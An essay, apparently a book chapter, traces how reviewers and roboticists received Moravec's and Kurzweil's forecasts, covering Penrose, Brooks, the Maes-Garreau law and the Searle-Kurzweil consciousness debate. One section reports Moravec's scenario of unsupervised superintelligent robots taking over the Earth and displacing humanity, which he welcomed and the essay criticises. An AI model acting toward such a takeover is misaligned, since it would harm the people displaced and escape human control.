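Ten years after the raw-power essay, McCarthy refereed the manuscript of *Mind Children* for Harvard University Press, filing his report on December 31, 1986. In *Review of Moravec's Mind Children*, McCarthy (1986) told the editor, Howard Boyer, to publish the book, mainly because it had "a large number of ideas that many readers will find interesting". He found some of them convincing and others not, and expected most readers to do the same. He said he could not sum the book up because "futurism" was too open-ended to have a single topic. He used the word for a kind of book, apparently without scorn, and expected this one to be popular with scientifically or technically minded readers.

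McCarthy then listed nine things to fix. Several were small, such as a misspelling of von Neumann and a description of the physicist Enrico Fermi as a "Manhattan Project scientist", which McCarthy thought would offend Fermi's widow. A page on the theory of computation had several errors, including the claim that the work of multiplying two matrices must grow as the cube of their size, when mathematicians had known a faster method for years. McCarthy still liked the skyhooks he had praised in 1980, but he could not see what they had to do with the rest of the book. He also wanted fuller references and, in the notes filed with the letter, a citation of at least one standard AI textbook.

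McCarthy commented only briefly on the forecasts. In the letter he called the projections of computer speed "rather well known material", and in the notes he called them "rather dull, though not inaccurate". He had doubted the raw-power essay, so "not inaccurate" was a real concession, but it covered only how fast computers would become, not what they would be able to do. He did not comment on the forecast of human-level AI within forty years, repeat his view that AI lacked ideas, or object to the prospect of machines replacing people. As a referee judging whether the book deserved publication, he may have thought these questions were for readers to settle.

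In his eighth and most serious criticism, McCarthy wrote that many of Moravec's proposals for building nanocomputers, machines with molecule-sized parts, involved "wishful thinking", and that the manuscript did not admit this enough. In the ninth, he suggested that Moravec might expand the chapter called "What am I?" Reviewers of the published book complained about related faults, so Moravec either made few changes in response to the report or did not go far enough.

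### What the reviewers accepted and attacked

The earliest review on Moravec's own list, *Book Reviews of Mind Children*, ran in the Washington Post on October 23, 1988. *The Souls of the New Machines* (1989), by M. Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for *Science* who had written a book about AI, ran in the New York Times on New Year's Day. Brad Leithauser, a poet and novelist, reviewed *Mind Children* for the New Yorker a week later. *Matter Over Mind* (1990), a long essay by Roger Penrose, appeared in The New York Review of Books a year after that. Penrose was a mathematical physicist at Oxford who had just published his own book against the idea that thinking is computation. None of these three reviewers was an AI researcher or a roboticist. McCarthy was Moravec's only peer among the four, and the public did not see his report.

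The reviewers were fairly kind to the forecast. Waldrop thought Moravec was at his best on whether such robots were possible. He found some of the steps sketchy, but he recommended the book for its chapters on robotics alone. Leithauser wrote that Moravec was so sober about the difficulty of making a robot move that even his most outlandish predictions deserved respect. That seems too generous, because Moravec's candor about the robots of the 1980s is good evidence of his honesty but doesn't show that he could tell when the difficulties would end.

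Penrose was more skeptical. He granted that Moravec's case "might not be an absurdly unreasonable one" for anyone who already believed thinking was computation, but he thought scientists knew too little about what the parts of the brain do for scaling up from the retina to be very convincing. He also disliked the idea of "equivalence". Moravec had rated the robots of the day as about equal to spiders, and Penrose said he would like to see a spider-sized robot spin a web. He added that a general-purpose computer that could do everything a spider does would have to be enormously superior to a spider in other ways. That is a fair criticism of Moravec's scale, though by the same reasoning a computer that matched people at everything would already far surpass them at most things.

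Hardly anyone raised the objection that McCarthy had put to Moravec in 1976. Leithauser mentioned how much "world knowledge" a robot would need, but none of the three reviewers argued that AI was short of ideas or that the programs might take much longer to develop than the hardware. They wrote instead about consciousness and whether the future Moravec described was a good one.

Waldrop and Leithauser complained that Moravec assumed his view of consciousness when he needed to argue for it. Waldrop believed that thought is a form of information processing, but he objected that Moravec did little more than say consciousness would be "emergent" in complex systems, even though the whole book depended on it, since robots without minds could hardly be humanity's heirs. Leithauser pointed out a slip in how Moravec wrote about robots' feelings. Moravec defined "pleasure" and "pain" as names for two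 signals in a robot's software, one that makes it likelier to continue what it is doing and one that interrupts it. He then dropped the quotation marks and wrote of a robot becoming "shy of human beings". Leithauser guessed that most experts would agree with Moravec that the mind is a kind of machine, but thought it unwise of him to skip the debate.

Waldrop also thought Moravec faltered on whether the future in the book was desirable. Moravec never doubted that what can be done will be done. He said little about unemployment or people's sense of purpose, and he mentioned war only in passing, although the military had long funded much of the research. Waldrop thought the first near-human machines might well be robot soldiers. Leithauser worried that people might make themselves extinct by becoming immortal, because mortality shapes human life so deeply that an immortal person would no longer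 be human. Both reviewers still recommended the book. Waldrop called Moravec's vision of the long-term future important and wanted a better book about it.

Penrose's main complaint was that Moravec did not separate established science from "wild speculation". His clearest example was Moravec's suggestion that future computers could recreate everyone who had ever lived by running the laws of physics backward from the present to recover every detail of the past. Penrose called this "a total misconception", because no increase in computing power would make it possible and nobody could know the present state of the world precisely enough. He did not object to science fiction as long as the author labeled it. McCarthy, who was far more sympathetic to AI, had asked for nearly the same labeling three years earlier.

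### Penrose's argument and Moravec's reply

Penrose's deeper disagreement was over whether a computer could think at all. He set out three positions:

1. The brain is a computer, and any machine that carries out the right computation is conscious, whatever its material. Penrose called this "strong AI" and attributed it to Moravec.
2. A computer could in principle simulate the brain and control a robot just as a person would, but the computation would not produce consciousness. This was the view of the philosopher John Searle.
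3. Conscious thinking depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate. This was Penrose's own view.

He found it disconcerting that Moravec ignored the second position, because that position makes the future described in the book much bleaker. If it is correct, machines could outdo people and take over, perhaps within forty years, without being conscious. People who had given up their bodies to join them would have handed the planet to "insentient robots".

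Penrose applied the same worry to the book's best-known scene, in which a robot surgeon works through a conscious patient's brain layer by layer, writing a program to imitate each one. The patient can press a button to switch between the tissue and the program, and if the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue. At the end the skull is empty and, according to Moravec, the mind is in the machine. Penrose replied that a patient might well not notice losing one small part of the brain, and would notice less and less as more of it disappeared, so awareness could fade without anyone detecting it.

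The button cannot settle this, because if the program imitates the tissue perfectly, the patient will report no difference whether or not any experience is being lost. On Penrose's view, however, the imitation must eventually fail, because the tissue does something no program can do. The patient's behavior would then go wrong in ways other people could see, even if the patient could not.

Penrose argued for the third position in his book, *The Emperor's New Mind*. The logician Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose held that mathematicians can see that such statements are true, so they cannot be following such rules, as a computer would. The usual objection is that they can see this only if they know the rules are consistent, and people have no infallible way of knowing that. McCarthy (1990)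 also rejected the argument, in *Another try at review of Penrose for Reason*, so he and his former student Moravec agreed on this question.

Technical readers on Usenet, the network of discussion groups that preceded web forums, argued about Penrose's essay. Lovejoy (1990), in *Re: Review of Penrose's review of Moravec*, asked why engineers could not build an artificial brain that used whatever physical process natural brains use. The group's moderator pointed out that Penrose allowed for this and was making a claim only about existing kinds of computers. The moderator also thought Penrose had done the field a favor compared with Searle, because Penrose's view was testable and would be disproved if people built genuinely intelligent computers.

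In *Re: Another letter to the New York Review* (1990), Radford Neal, a computer scientist at Toronto, defended Penrose's argument as at least coherent. He imagined that Penrose could reliably solve a type of problem that mathematicians have proved no program can solve in general. It would then be reasonable to conclude that Penrose's brain, and the laws of physics, did something beyond computation. Such an ability would be evidence for the third position, but nobody has displayed it.

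Moravec replied directly to Penrose in *Letter from Moravec to Penrose* (1992), which a librarians' association printed in a collection on thinking robots. His *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* (1995) reviewed Penrose's next book, *Shadows of the Mind*, for the journal *Psyche*.

Moravec gave his general answer on consciousness that same year in *Superhumanism*, a Wired profile by Platt (1995). He held that a robot able to understand human behavior could be programmed to act as if it were conscious and to say that it was, and that nobody could then prove otherwise. He had been thinking along these lines since high school, when he asked a fellow student at what point a person would stop being human if their neurons were replaced one at a time with artificial parts.

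This is a reasonable reply to anyone who claims to know that robots cannot be conscious, but a weak one to Penrose, who worried that people would give up their bodies on the assumption that the machines would be conscious. If nobody can tell whether a machine is conscious, the operation Moravec had described as safe is a gamble for the patient.

### A welcome succession

The reviewers were reacting above all to Moravec's displacement claim, that intelligent machines will outcompete and replace biological humans. He based it on a history of information. In *After Life*, an article he adapted from the book, he described a person as the product of a DNA tape of about a billion bits, which evolution had selected over at least three billion years. In his account, nervous systems that could learn were a second, faster kind of evolution, because a new experiment no longer required a new body. Animals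 then began to pass on by example what they had learned. Eventually, Moravec thought, machines would carry this inheritance forward without help from biology, and DNA would be "out of a job".

He did not expect anyone to stop this, because countries that held back would lose out economically to those that built robots as fast as they could. Nor did he want anyone to stop it, because he saw the machines as "mind children", products of human culture in which people could take pride. People would live off the machines' labor for a while and then, like aged parents, quietly fade away. Those who preferred to go along with the machines could upload their minds.

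Four years later, in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, a talk to librarians, Moravec (1992) made that last offer sound much less attractive. He imagined uploaded people earning a living among artificial minds, in a world where memory and computing time were the necessities of life. They would do badly, because a human mind needs a simulated body and familiar surroundings to stay sane, and these take up computing power that its competitors could use for work. Moravec compared the uploaded person to a diver in a heavy suit among acrobatic dolphins. To keep up, people would discard the simulated body, then simplify their senses, then replace their inner thought processes with programs bought from the AIs. What remained would be clear and powerful, he wrote, but no longer human in any sense. On this account, uploading slows the replacement of human beings but does not prevent it.

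The 1995 profile in Wired gives the fullest version of how humanity would end. By about 2040, Moravec told Platt, robots would do every job better than people. The companies that owned them would pay a tax, and everyone would live on the proceeds from birth. Some companies would move factories and research into space. If one went bankrupt and abandoned its machines there, they would become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife", which would compete and evolve without supervision and eventually want the Earth's material. Moravec did not think humanity would last long after that, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". The machines might later recreate people in simulation out of historical interest. He put the probability of his projection at 50 percent or more.

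Platt asked what would stop the robot companies from cheating and stealing long before then. Moravec proposed police and antitrust rules written into the robots' programs. Platt thought the arrangement still looked unstable, and Moravec agreed: "It is unstable." He said everything would depend on how people designed the machines and the laws governing them, which he called the most important thing humanity would ever do. But he also said that people like him had about as much influence as "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". These views are hard to reconcile, because if careful design decides how the succession turns out, the designers have influence and can be blamed for what they choose to build.

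Moravec also argued that nobody would be forced to accept the robots, because people would buy a cleaning robot, then one that learned, then one that talked like a friend, and could refuse at each step. But buying a cleaning robot isn't agreeing to the replacement of the human race, and people who refused to buy one would be replaced too. When Platt asked about the rights of people who did not want this, Moravec answered that they would get used to it and should enjoy the wealth.

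When Platt described the outcome as humanity's demise, Moravec rejected the word. He said the robots would be a continuation of humanity, and would no more mean its extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults. The comparison works if what matters about humanity is its knowledge and culture, which the machines would inherit. It works less well for the people alive at the time, because children do not normally kill their parents by displacing them, as the robots would if they took over the planet and left people nowhere to live.

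### Weizenbaum's charge

Joseph Weizenbaum, who taught at MIT, made the harshest accusation against Moravec. He became famous in the 1960s for ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and turned against AI partly because so many people took the program seriously. He was a Jewish refugee whose family left Nazi Germany when he was a boy.

In Huxiu's retelling of the 2026 interview, Moravec recalled a debate with Weizenbaum in Germany, where the audience was clearly on Weizenbaum's side. Weizenbaum argued that they were basically discussing the genocide of biological humans. Moravec remembered thinking, "well, you know, no species lasts forever."

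The only account of this exchange is Moravec's own, given decades later, and his wording has passed through a Chinese translation. The exchange may be the 1990 debate listed on his CV. His account is more credible because it does not flatter him and because it resembles a view Platt attributed to Weizenbaum in 1995, that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Platt does not say where Weizenbaum made the comparison or why.

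Genocide normally means an intention to destroy a people, and Moravec had no such intention. He wanted the last generations of humans to be rich and comfortable, and he thought the machines would be fond of them. But Weizenbaum had reason to object more strongly than the published reviews had. Moravec expected his field's work to end in the disappearance of every human being, said so cheerfully, and went on with the work. Waldrop had complained that the book said too little about jobs and dignity, while Weizenbaum objected to the goal itself.

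Moravec's appeal to the fact that species die out fails as a defense, because every individual dies too, and nobody thinks that excuses hastening a death. To answer Weizenbaum, Moravec needed to show that the machines would be worth more than the people they replaced, or that people would freely choose to give way to them. He tried to show the first by claiming that the robots would be humanity's children, but this depended on the robots having minds, an assumption all three reviewers had asked him to defend.

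## Robot, 1999: what other roboticists made of Moravec

In *Robot*, his second book, Moravec described the products he expected before human-level AI, starting with household cleaning machines. Roboticists could judge this forecast better than they could most of *Mind Children*, because some of them were trying to build and sell such machines.

### From the vacuum cleaner to the universal robot

Moravec presented the plan at Stanford in April 2000, in a talk that organism.earth has transcribed. He began by explaining why robots sold so badly. The factory vehicles of the 1960s followed signals from buried wires. By the 1980s, microprocessors let robots steer by wall markers or by a special program for each route, but a specialist had to install each robot. Robot cleaning machines had failed because a business had to call the specialist back for every new area it wanted cleaned, and paying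 someone the minimum wage to push a machine around was cheaper.

Moravec's solution was a robot that makes its own map. A factory worker could lead it along a route once, and it would memorize the surroundings and find its own way afterward. Research robots with two-dimensional maps could already run down hallways, but they got lost or stuck about once a day. Moravec estimated that robots with three-dimensional maps would go months between failures, which was probably good enough for a first range of products. The Stanford Cart had taken five hours to map about thirty objects. A robot with 1,000 MIPS could use its cameras to map hundreds of thousands of points about once a second. That much computing power, about equal to a guppy on Moravec's scale, had been out of reach for most of the 1990s.

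He expected these maps to appear on industrial vehicles within five years and in a home vacuum cleaner before 2010. The cleaner would explore the house when first switched on, then work when nobody was home, recharge and empty itself at a docking station, and need a person to clear out the dust about once a month. (*Robot* had suggested a slightly earlier date for home cleaning robots, about 2005.) The market for these cleaners would lead to larger machines with arms, which could put things away and scrub toilets. Perhaps as soon as 2010, they would become "universal robots", able to do any simple chore for which somebody had written a program.

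Universal robots would then develop through four generations, about ten years apart:

1. A robot comparable to a lizard runs its programs and learns nothing.
2. A robot comparable to a mouse learns by conditioning. Each step in a program has alternatives, and the robot comes to prefer those that have turned out well. Its owner can also tell it not to do something.
3. A robot comparable to a monkey rehearses its actions in a simulation of the world before it tries them, and it can learn by imitation. The simulation includes people, so the robot knows, for instance, that its owner likes *The X-Files*. It can chat about its plans for the day but understands only concrete things and places.
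4. A robot comparable to a human being adds a reasoning program, which makes abstract plans and tests them in the simulation.

This was a better forecast than the one in *Mind Children*, because Moravec described what the programs would have to do as well as how fast the computers would be. He also gave the programmers more time than his hardware curve required. Going from the guppy's 1,000 MIPS to the 100 million he estimated for a person takes about 17 doublings. Over forty years, that is one doubling every 2.4 years, but by his own count computing per dollar was doubling about every year in the late 1990s.

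The plan is weakest at the third generation. A robot that knows what every object in the house is for, and how everyone there feels about it, has much of the common sense that AI researchers had failed for decades to program. Moravec explained how the robot would correct its simulation when events didn't match it, but he barely explained how the robot would acquire that knowledge.

Moravec's dates had also begun to slip. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he expected computing power to grow a thousandfold during the 1990s and make reptile-like machines possible, and he repeated this in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994). By 2000 he put machines only at the level of a guppy and had moved lizard-level machines to 2010. The forecast had slipped ten years in seven, which is a lot even for a forecast of what computers would make possible rather than of what anyone would sell.

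The cleaning robot, at least, came earlier than Moravec had forecast. iRobot, a company Rodney Brooks had co-founded, began selling the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002. Moravec was right that people would buy a cleaning robot, but wrong that the first successful one would need to map the house. The Roomba wandered around the floor and turned when it bumped into something, and it was cheap enough that people bought it anyway.

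### What Brooks granted and what he denied

The press did not always choose roboticists to review *Robot*. The *New York Times* chose a philosopher, and the science-fiction magazine F&SF reviewed the book together with Kurzweil's and compared the pair to "nonfiction sf". Brooks was much better placed to judge it, because he directed MIT's AI laboratory and had known Moravec for years. *Review of Flesh and Machines* (Kurzweil, 2002) mentions Brooks's story of their first meeting, when Moravec was living in his laboratory at Stanford and musing about skyhooks and robots shaped like trees.

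Brooks and Moravec designed robots in nearly opposite ways. Moravec wanted a robot to build a detailed map and plan its path. Brooks connected sensors to motors through many simple rules, with no central map or plan, and his six-legged robot Genghis scrambled over rough ground this way. Brooks's method works well where people and objects keep moving, because a detailed plan soon goes out of date, but less well when a robot has to fetch something from another room.

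Brooks did agree with Moravec, though, that machines could match people. In *Flesh and Machines*, Brooks (2002) called a person "a big bag of skin full of biomolecules" and argued that since people are machines and have emotions, a machine can have emotions. He thought the same was true of consciousness. If engineers built an exact copy of a person, he reasoned, it would surely be conscious. They could then alter the design a little at a time until they had something made of silicon and steel that worked in the same way. This argument resembles Moravec's story of the brain surgeon, and Penrose's reply to that story could be made to it too. But Brooks clearly didn't reject Moravec's forecasts because he believed minds need flesh. He thought that critics such as Penrose were defending the idea that human beings are special.

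He doubted that computing power was the main thing missing. Some of his evidence came from artificial life, the attempt to reproduce living processes in computers. Around 1990 the biologist Tom Ray wrote Tierra, a simulated world that began with one small program that copied itself. Copying errors introduced variety, and the programs competed for computer time. Soon parasites evolved that were less than half the size of the original program and relied on larger programs to copy them. This excited other researchers. Ray and his colleagues then spent years on further experiments, some on thousands of computers connected over the internet, but nothing much more interesting appeared.

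Brooks considered four reasons why robots and artificial life kept stalling. Researchers might have a few settings wrong, their test environments might be too simple, their computers might be too slow, or they might be missing something about how living things work. He doubted that slow computers were to blame, because researchers had always complained about them while computing power doubled every eighteen months to two years.

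Brooks also gave evidence that speed alone could produce something that looked like a new ability. Deep Blue used essentially the same method as a chess program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT in the mid-1960s, but it examined 200 million positions a second, compared with a few hundred for Greenblatt's program. Kasparov felt that Deep Blue played as though it had a plan. Brooks still doubted that speed would be enough for everything else.

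Moravec's point that most of those doublings had never reached AI researchers' own machines partly answers this. Even the 1,000 MIPS available in 2000 was a hundred-thousandth of his estimate for the brain. A shortage that large could still have been holding the field back, even if it had once been worse. Tierra is harder for him to explain, because thousands of extra computers made so little difference to it.

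Brooks thought the fourth explanation was the most likely. He called the missing ingredient "the juice" and thought it was probably some new mathematics rather than new physics. He suspected that AI researchers were like programmers trying to simulate falling objects without knowing about mass. Their simulation works at first, because objects fall at the same rate whatever they weigh. But when they try to simulate collisions, no amount of tuning or computing power makes the results come out right.

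If Brooks was right, nobody could predict the date of human-level AI from the price of chips. The field would need what he called "a few Einsteins or Edisons", and nobody could know when they would appear or whether they would be clever enough. Brooks repeated a story that his MIT colleague Patrick Winston told students about a pet raccoon that was very good with its hands. It had never occurred to Winston that raccoons might one day build a robot raccoon. But the juice is only a hunch. Brooks admitted that he had no data for it, and he had criticized Penrose for the same fault.

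To illustrate the first explanation, Brooks imagined that neural networks, programs built from layers of simple artificial neurons, might work better with five layers than with the usual three. He doubted that such a change would be enough, because he thought somebody would already have found the right combination. About ten years later, networks with many more layers, trained with far more data and computing power, became the dominant method in computer vision. They became good at recognizing objects, one of the tasks that Brooks had expected to require the juice. For perception, at least, Moravec was closer to the truth about what was missing.

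Brooks was optimistic about household robots. Beliefnet's *Robots R Us* (2002) reports that he expected robots that could dust, do laundry and straighten the towels to be practical within twenty years. By 2022, ordinary homes still had no laundry robots, so his timetable for housework was no more reliable than Moravec's. He and Moravec disagreed much more about what would follow household robots, and most of all about uploading.

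### The forecasters' birthdays

Brooks attacked uploading by retelling a talk by Pattie Maes, his former postdoctoral student, who became a researcher at MIT's Media Lab. The talk, "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", was given in 1993 at Ars Electronica, a festival of technology and art in Linz, Austria. Maes had found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted that consciousness could be copied into silicon, and plotted the dates they gave against when they would turn seventy. Brooks wrote that the years matched for every one of them, "Just in the nick of time!" (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All*, 2013).

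The technology writer Kevin Kelly reports in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on The Technium, that Maes never wrote up the talk or kept the data. She had also noticed that the hopeful forecasters were all men. She guessed that women might want this sort of immortality less, because pregnancy and birth already give them a more physical way to copy themselves.

Fourteen years after the talk, Kelly and a researcher collected as many predictions of the singularity as they could find. In half of them, the singularity came before the forecaster's death, assuming that everyone would live to 100. Kelly turned the idea into a law, that most favorable predictions about future technology fall just within the forecaster's own lifetime. He called it the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and Joel Garreau, a journalist who had noticed the same hope. Kelly's chart is poor evidence for the law, because only half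 of the predictions fell within the forecaster's lifetime, and a forty-year-old who expects to live to 100 has sixty years in which to put the date.

A better test uses the forecasters' ages. If people choose dates that they can live to see, sixty-year-olds should expect human-level AI much sooner than thirty-year-olds do. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who study AI forecasting, found no good evidence of this pattern in 95 dated predictions collected for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* gives a correlation of −0.017 in MIRI's data between a person's age and the number of years until they expected AI. Older people expected it slightly sooner, but age accounts for only about 0.03 percent of the variation.

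This is good evidence against the law as a general rule about AI forecasts, but weaker evidence against Maes's claim. She looked only at people who predicted uploading, while MIRI's data covers human-level AI, and someone with no hope of being uploaded has no special reason to want AI before they die. Her claim could still be true of a small group, but nobody can check without her data.

There is also a more ordinary explanation for what she saw. Meridian Magazine's *Can We Become Immortal and Superintelligent by Uploading Our Brains to Supercomputers* quotes a finding that people tend to predict AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they make the prediction. A 45-year-old forecaster who does this will pick a date when they would be 60 to 70, even if they aren't thinking about immortality.

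Moravec and Kurzweil fit the law only loosely. Both were born in 1948 and turned seventy in 2018. Moravec would be eighty in 2028, the date he gave in *Mind Children*, and over a hundred in 2050, the date he gave later. If he had been hoping the technology would rescue him, he would probably not have moved the date back or made uploading sound as unattractive as he did in 1992.

The criticism fits Kurzweil better. He expected people to copy their minds by the 2030s, when he would be in his eighties or early nineties, and he put the singularity in 2045, when he would be 97. He also recommended diet, exercise and vitamin supplements for the meantime, according to Meridian Magazine. He plainly hoped to live to see his forecasts come true. That is a reason to check his assumptions carefully, especially the extra decade he allowed for software, where he had the most freedom to choose a convenient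 number, but it isn't evidence that any particular assumption is wrong.

### Geraci at Moravec's old institute

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College in New York, took the comparison with immortality much further. He argued in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Moravec and Kurzweil had given Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world a technological form. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, summarize the belief he found in their books:

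- Mind and body are separate, as software and hardware are, and the mind is what matters.
- People suffer because their biological minds learn slowly and then die.
- A glorious new world of computation will end this suffering.
- People will enter that world by uploading their minds into machines.

Ancient texts such as the Book of Revelation have a similar plot, in which God will soon defeat evil and establish a new kingdom where the faithful will live forever in glorified bodies. Moravec even included a resurrection, since he thought future computers might recreate the dead. Geraci also saw a parallel in the order of events. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the world ends, and in Moravec's future, robots provide people with a period of ease before biological life gives way.

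Before Geraci, Heise's *The Sacred Cyborg* had accused the "disciples" of Moravec and Minsky of seeking spiritual salvation in machines, and added that their AI, like the Christian apocalypse, is always postponed. Brooks (2017) likewise called belief in the singularity "techno religion".

The parallels are real, but they are closest in the books' last chapters, on uploading and the far future, and have little to do with the retina or the price of computing. Moravec fits the pattern less well than Kurzweil. In his story, most people quietly fade away and those who upload themselves do not stay human for long, a much worse fate than that of the faithful in Revelation.

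A shared plot also does not prove that one story came from the other, since people who have never read Revelation want to avoid death too. Geraci's best evidence for a cultural influence is a comparison with Japan. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) describes Shinto priests blessing new factory robots and a Japanese roboticist, Masahiro Mori, who wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. In those traditions, a robot can take part in religious life without anyone having to leave their body and move into it. One contrast between two cultures can't settle the matter, but it suggests that uploading is not the only hope people might attach to robots. The scholar Syed Mustafa Ali objected that Geraci's account leaves out race and colonialism.

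Geraci wrote that the religious ideas deserved public debate whether or not the predictions were accurate, because the books were shaping what the public and governments expected from robotics. He did not claim that the parallels made the forecasts false.

Geraci also visited Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute and asked people there about Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts. Many said they had never discussed them before. Many of the older faculty knew Moravec, and many had read *Mind Children*. Most of the graduate students had arrived after Moravec left, and quite a few knew the ideas from science fiction. Geraci concluded that robotics research does not depend on these promises, which is plausible because work such as building a firefighting robot does not require a theory of immortality.

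Geraci's visit is the closest thing to a record of what Moravec's own colleagues thought, but the evidence is limited. Geraci describes their answers with words like "many" and "quite a few" and gives no numbers. People who had never discussed the forecasts may have thought them wrong, thought them right but useless for their work, or been busy. Huxiu's account of Moravec's career also reports that almost nobody took his 1988 forecast seriously, but that is a journalist's summary, not a count of roboticists. Geraci visited after Moravec had left, so he could not observe how colleagues treated Moravec while he was writing *Robot*.

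Geraci had better data on hobbyists. In a survey publicized partly by the website robots.net, 30 percent of robot enthusiasts had read at least one book of the kind he was studying, and Moravec and Kurzweil were by far the most popular authors. Respondents were probably keener readers than most, and they may not have believed what they read. Some professionals were uneasy about the attention. A roboticist quoted in *Cult of Kurzweil* (2011) found it "a little disturbing" that IEEE Spectrum, a professional magazine for engineers, had devoted a special issue to the singularity.

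## The Age of Spiritual Machines, 1999: the argument over consciousness

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil used "spiritual" to mean conscious. He argued from the price of computing that people would leave their brains behind and live on as software. Engineers could check the prices, but his claim also raised a question philosophers had debated for decades, whether a copied mind would feel anything. The philosophers' best-known reply was the consciousness objection, that a computer, however capable, would have no mind or experience.

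Scientists who reviewed the book weren't necessarily harder on the forecast. In *Exit Homo sapiens, stage left* (1999), John Casti of the Santa Fe Institute, a research center for complex systems, reviewed it for *Nature* together with Moravec's *Robot*. He wrote that all the available evidence supported the law of accelerating returns "completely", and that anyone who accepted the law should expect machines to replace people soon as the leading intellectual force on Earth. His evidence was that the first MIPS had taken ninety years to achieve and that another now took a day. This evidence concerns only hardware, and he did not ask where the programs would come from.

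### Searle's rooms

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, reviewed Kurzweil's book in the issue of The New York Review of Books dated April 8, 1999, under the title "I Married a Computer". He relied on the Chinese room argument, which he had first published in 1980:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits locked in a room with a program written out as a book of rules.
2. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the symbols and passes back the ones that the rules prescribe.
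3. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese.
4. A computer running the same program also just follows rules for handling symbols. So running a program is not enough to produce understanding.

Searle added a chess version of his Chinese Room argument for Kurzweil's readers, in which a man who has never learned chess wins by looking up symbols that mean nothing to him. He argued that Deep Blue was in the same situation. It searched moves and countermoves about twelve levels deep, and up to forty in some positions. It then scored each final position, using about 8,000 factors according to IBM, and worked backward to find the best move. None of this required the machine to know that the symbols stood for chess pieces. Searle thought Kasparov's real opponents were the engineers.

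Searle then granted, for the sake of argument, that computers would do everything Kurzweil said they would. He held that this was irrelevant to consciousness, because Kurzweil had confused simulating a process with duplicating it. Searle argued that brains cause consciousness through particular biological processes, and that a program modeling those processes would not produce consciousness, just as a perfect computer model of a stomach would not digest a pizza.

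He saw no objection in principle to an artificial brain made with different chemistry, as long as it could cause consciousness as a real brain does. Engineers built artificial hearts after learning what a heart does, but nobody yet knew how the brain produces experience. He also admitted that he could not prove that a computer, or even his chair, was unconscious.

Searle thought this confusion came from a deeper one. A molecule is a molecule regardless of what people think, but a piece of paper is money only because people treat it as money. He thought computation was like money in this respect, because a circuit switches between voltages and people interpret the result as arithmetic. He found the word "intelligence" ambiguous in the same way. He was more intelligent than his dog because he had thoughts the dog could not have, while a pocket calculator was more intelligent than he was only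 in the sense that it gave people better answers.

### Kurzweil's letter and Searle's rejoinder

Kurzweil replied in a letter in the May 20 issue of The New York Review of Books. He complained that Searle had ignored his main thesis, which was that computing power was not enough and that the software would come from studying the brain.

Kurzweil argued that the man in Searle's Chinese room is only one part of a larger system, and that the understanding lies in the whole pattern of the program and the billions of notes the man would need to make. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," he wrote. He also thought Searle had contradicted himself, because a good questioner would soon expose a machine that understood nothing.

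Searle answered that the man does not understand Chinese because he has no way to get from the symbols to their meaning, and that the whole system has no way to do so either.

Kurzweil's reply weakens Searle's argument but doesn't establish his own view. The man's ignorance doesn't prove that the whole system is ignorant, but that doesn't show that the system understands anything. Searle needed the further premise that no amount of symbol handling produces meaning, which Kurzweil denied. Kurzweil's charge of contradiction has a similar weakness, since it assumes that good answers prove understanding.

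Kurzweil said he was proposing a "functionally equivalent re-creation", not a simulation or a duplicate, and gave the example of an artificial stomach, which could digest a pizza if it were well designed. Searle replied that the phrase obscured the problem, because his calculator was functionally equivalent to him at producing sums but did not have the thoughts he had when he did arithmetic.

Searle had the better of this exchange, because an artificial stomach digests by acting on food, and he had already allowed for an artificial brain that worked in a comparable way. Kurzweil needed an example in which running a program is enough, such as a simulated calculator, which really does add. The dispute therefore depends on whether consciousness is more like digestion or addition, and neither man gave an argument that would convince anyone who did not already agree with him.

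Kurzweil's other argument started from implants. Surgeons were already replacing small parts of the nervous system with electronics, for example to treat deafness, and nobody thought this made the patients less human. He saw no clear line between one implant and a whole artificial brain. Searle had replied in his review that the argument abandoned the book's thesis that people "will be software, not hardware", because an implant works through its physical effects on the brain.

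### McGinn's review and Moravec's letters

Colin McGinn's *Hello, HAL* (1999) appeared in the *New York Times* three months before Searle's review. It covered Kurzweil's book together with *Robot* and Neil Gershenfeld's *When Things Start to Think*. McGinn rated Kurzweil's the best of the three, which gave "the most bits for your buck".

But McGinn denied that computation would yield experience. He criticized all three books for relying too much on the Turing test, according to Tech Monitor. He saw the test as an application of behaviorism, the doctrine that having a mind is just behaving in certain ways, which even psychologists had given up. He also thought scientists knew too little about how brains produce consciousness for the three men to assume that anyone could build a conscious machine, however powerful computers became. This is more cautious than Searle's position, because this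 ignorance is no reason to think a conscious machine is impossible.

McGinn called the Chinese room argument "devastating". Moravec (1999) objected in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999*, estimating that a person following the rules by hand would need perhaps 50,000 years to produce one second of intelligent conversation. Moravec argued that the understanding would be in the changing pattern of symbols on a mountain of paper, so it hardly mattered that the person lacked it. He wrote that computer scientists found this natural because they saw the same pattern in a computer's memory represent a number at one time and a snippet of sound at another.

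When Searle's review came out, Moravec sent a longer letter explaining where he thought experience comes from. People attribute beliefs and feelings to one another. Moravec (1999) argued in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999* that a machine that can do this can also attribute them to itself, and that this gives it an inner life that does not depend on outside observers. But Searle had already pointed out that he could program his own computer to print "I am conscious", so Moravec needed to explain what makes self-attribution more than a complicated version of that.

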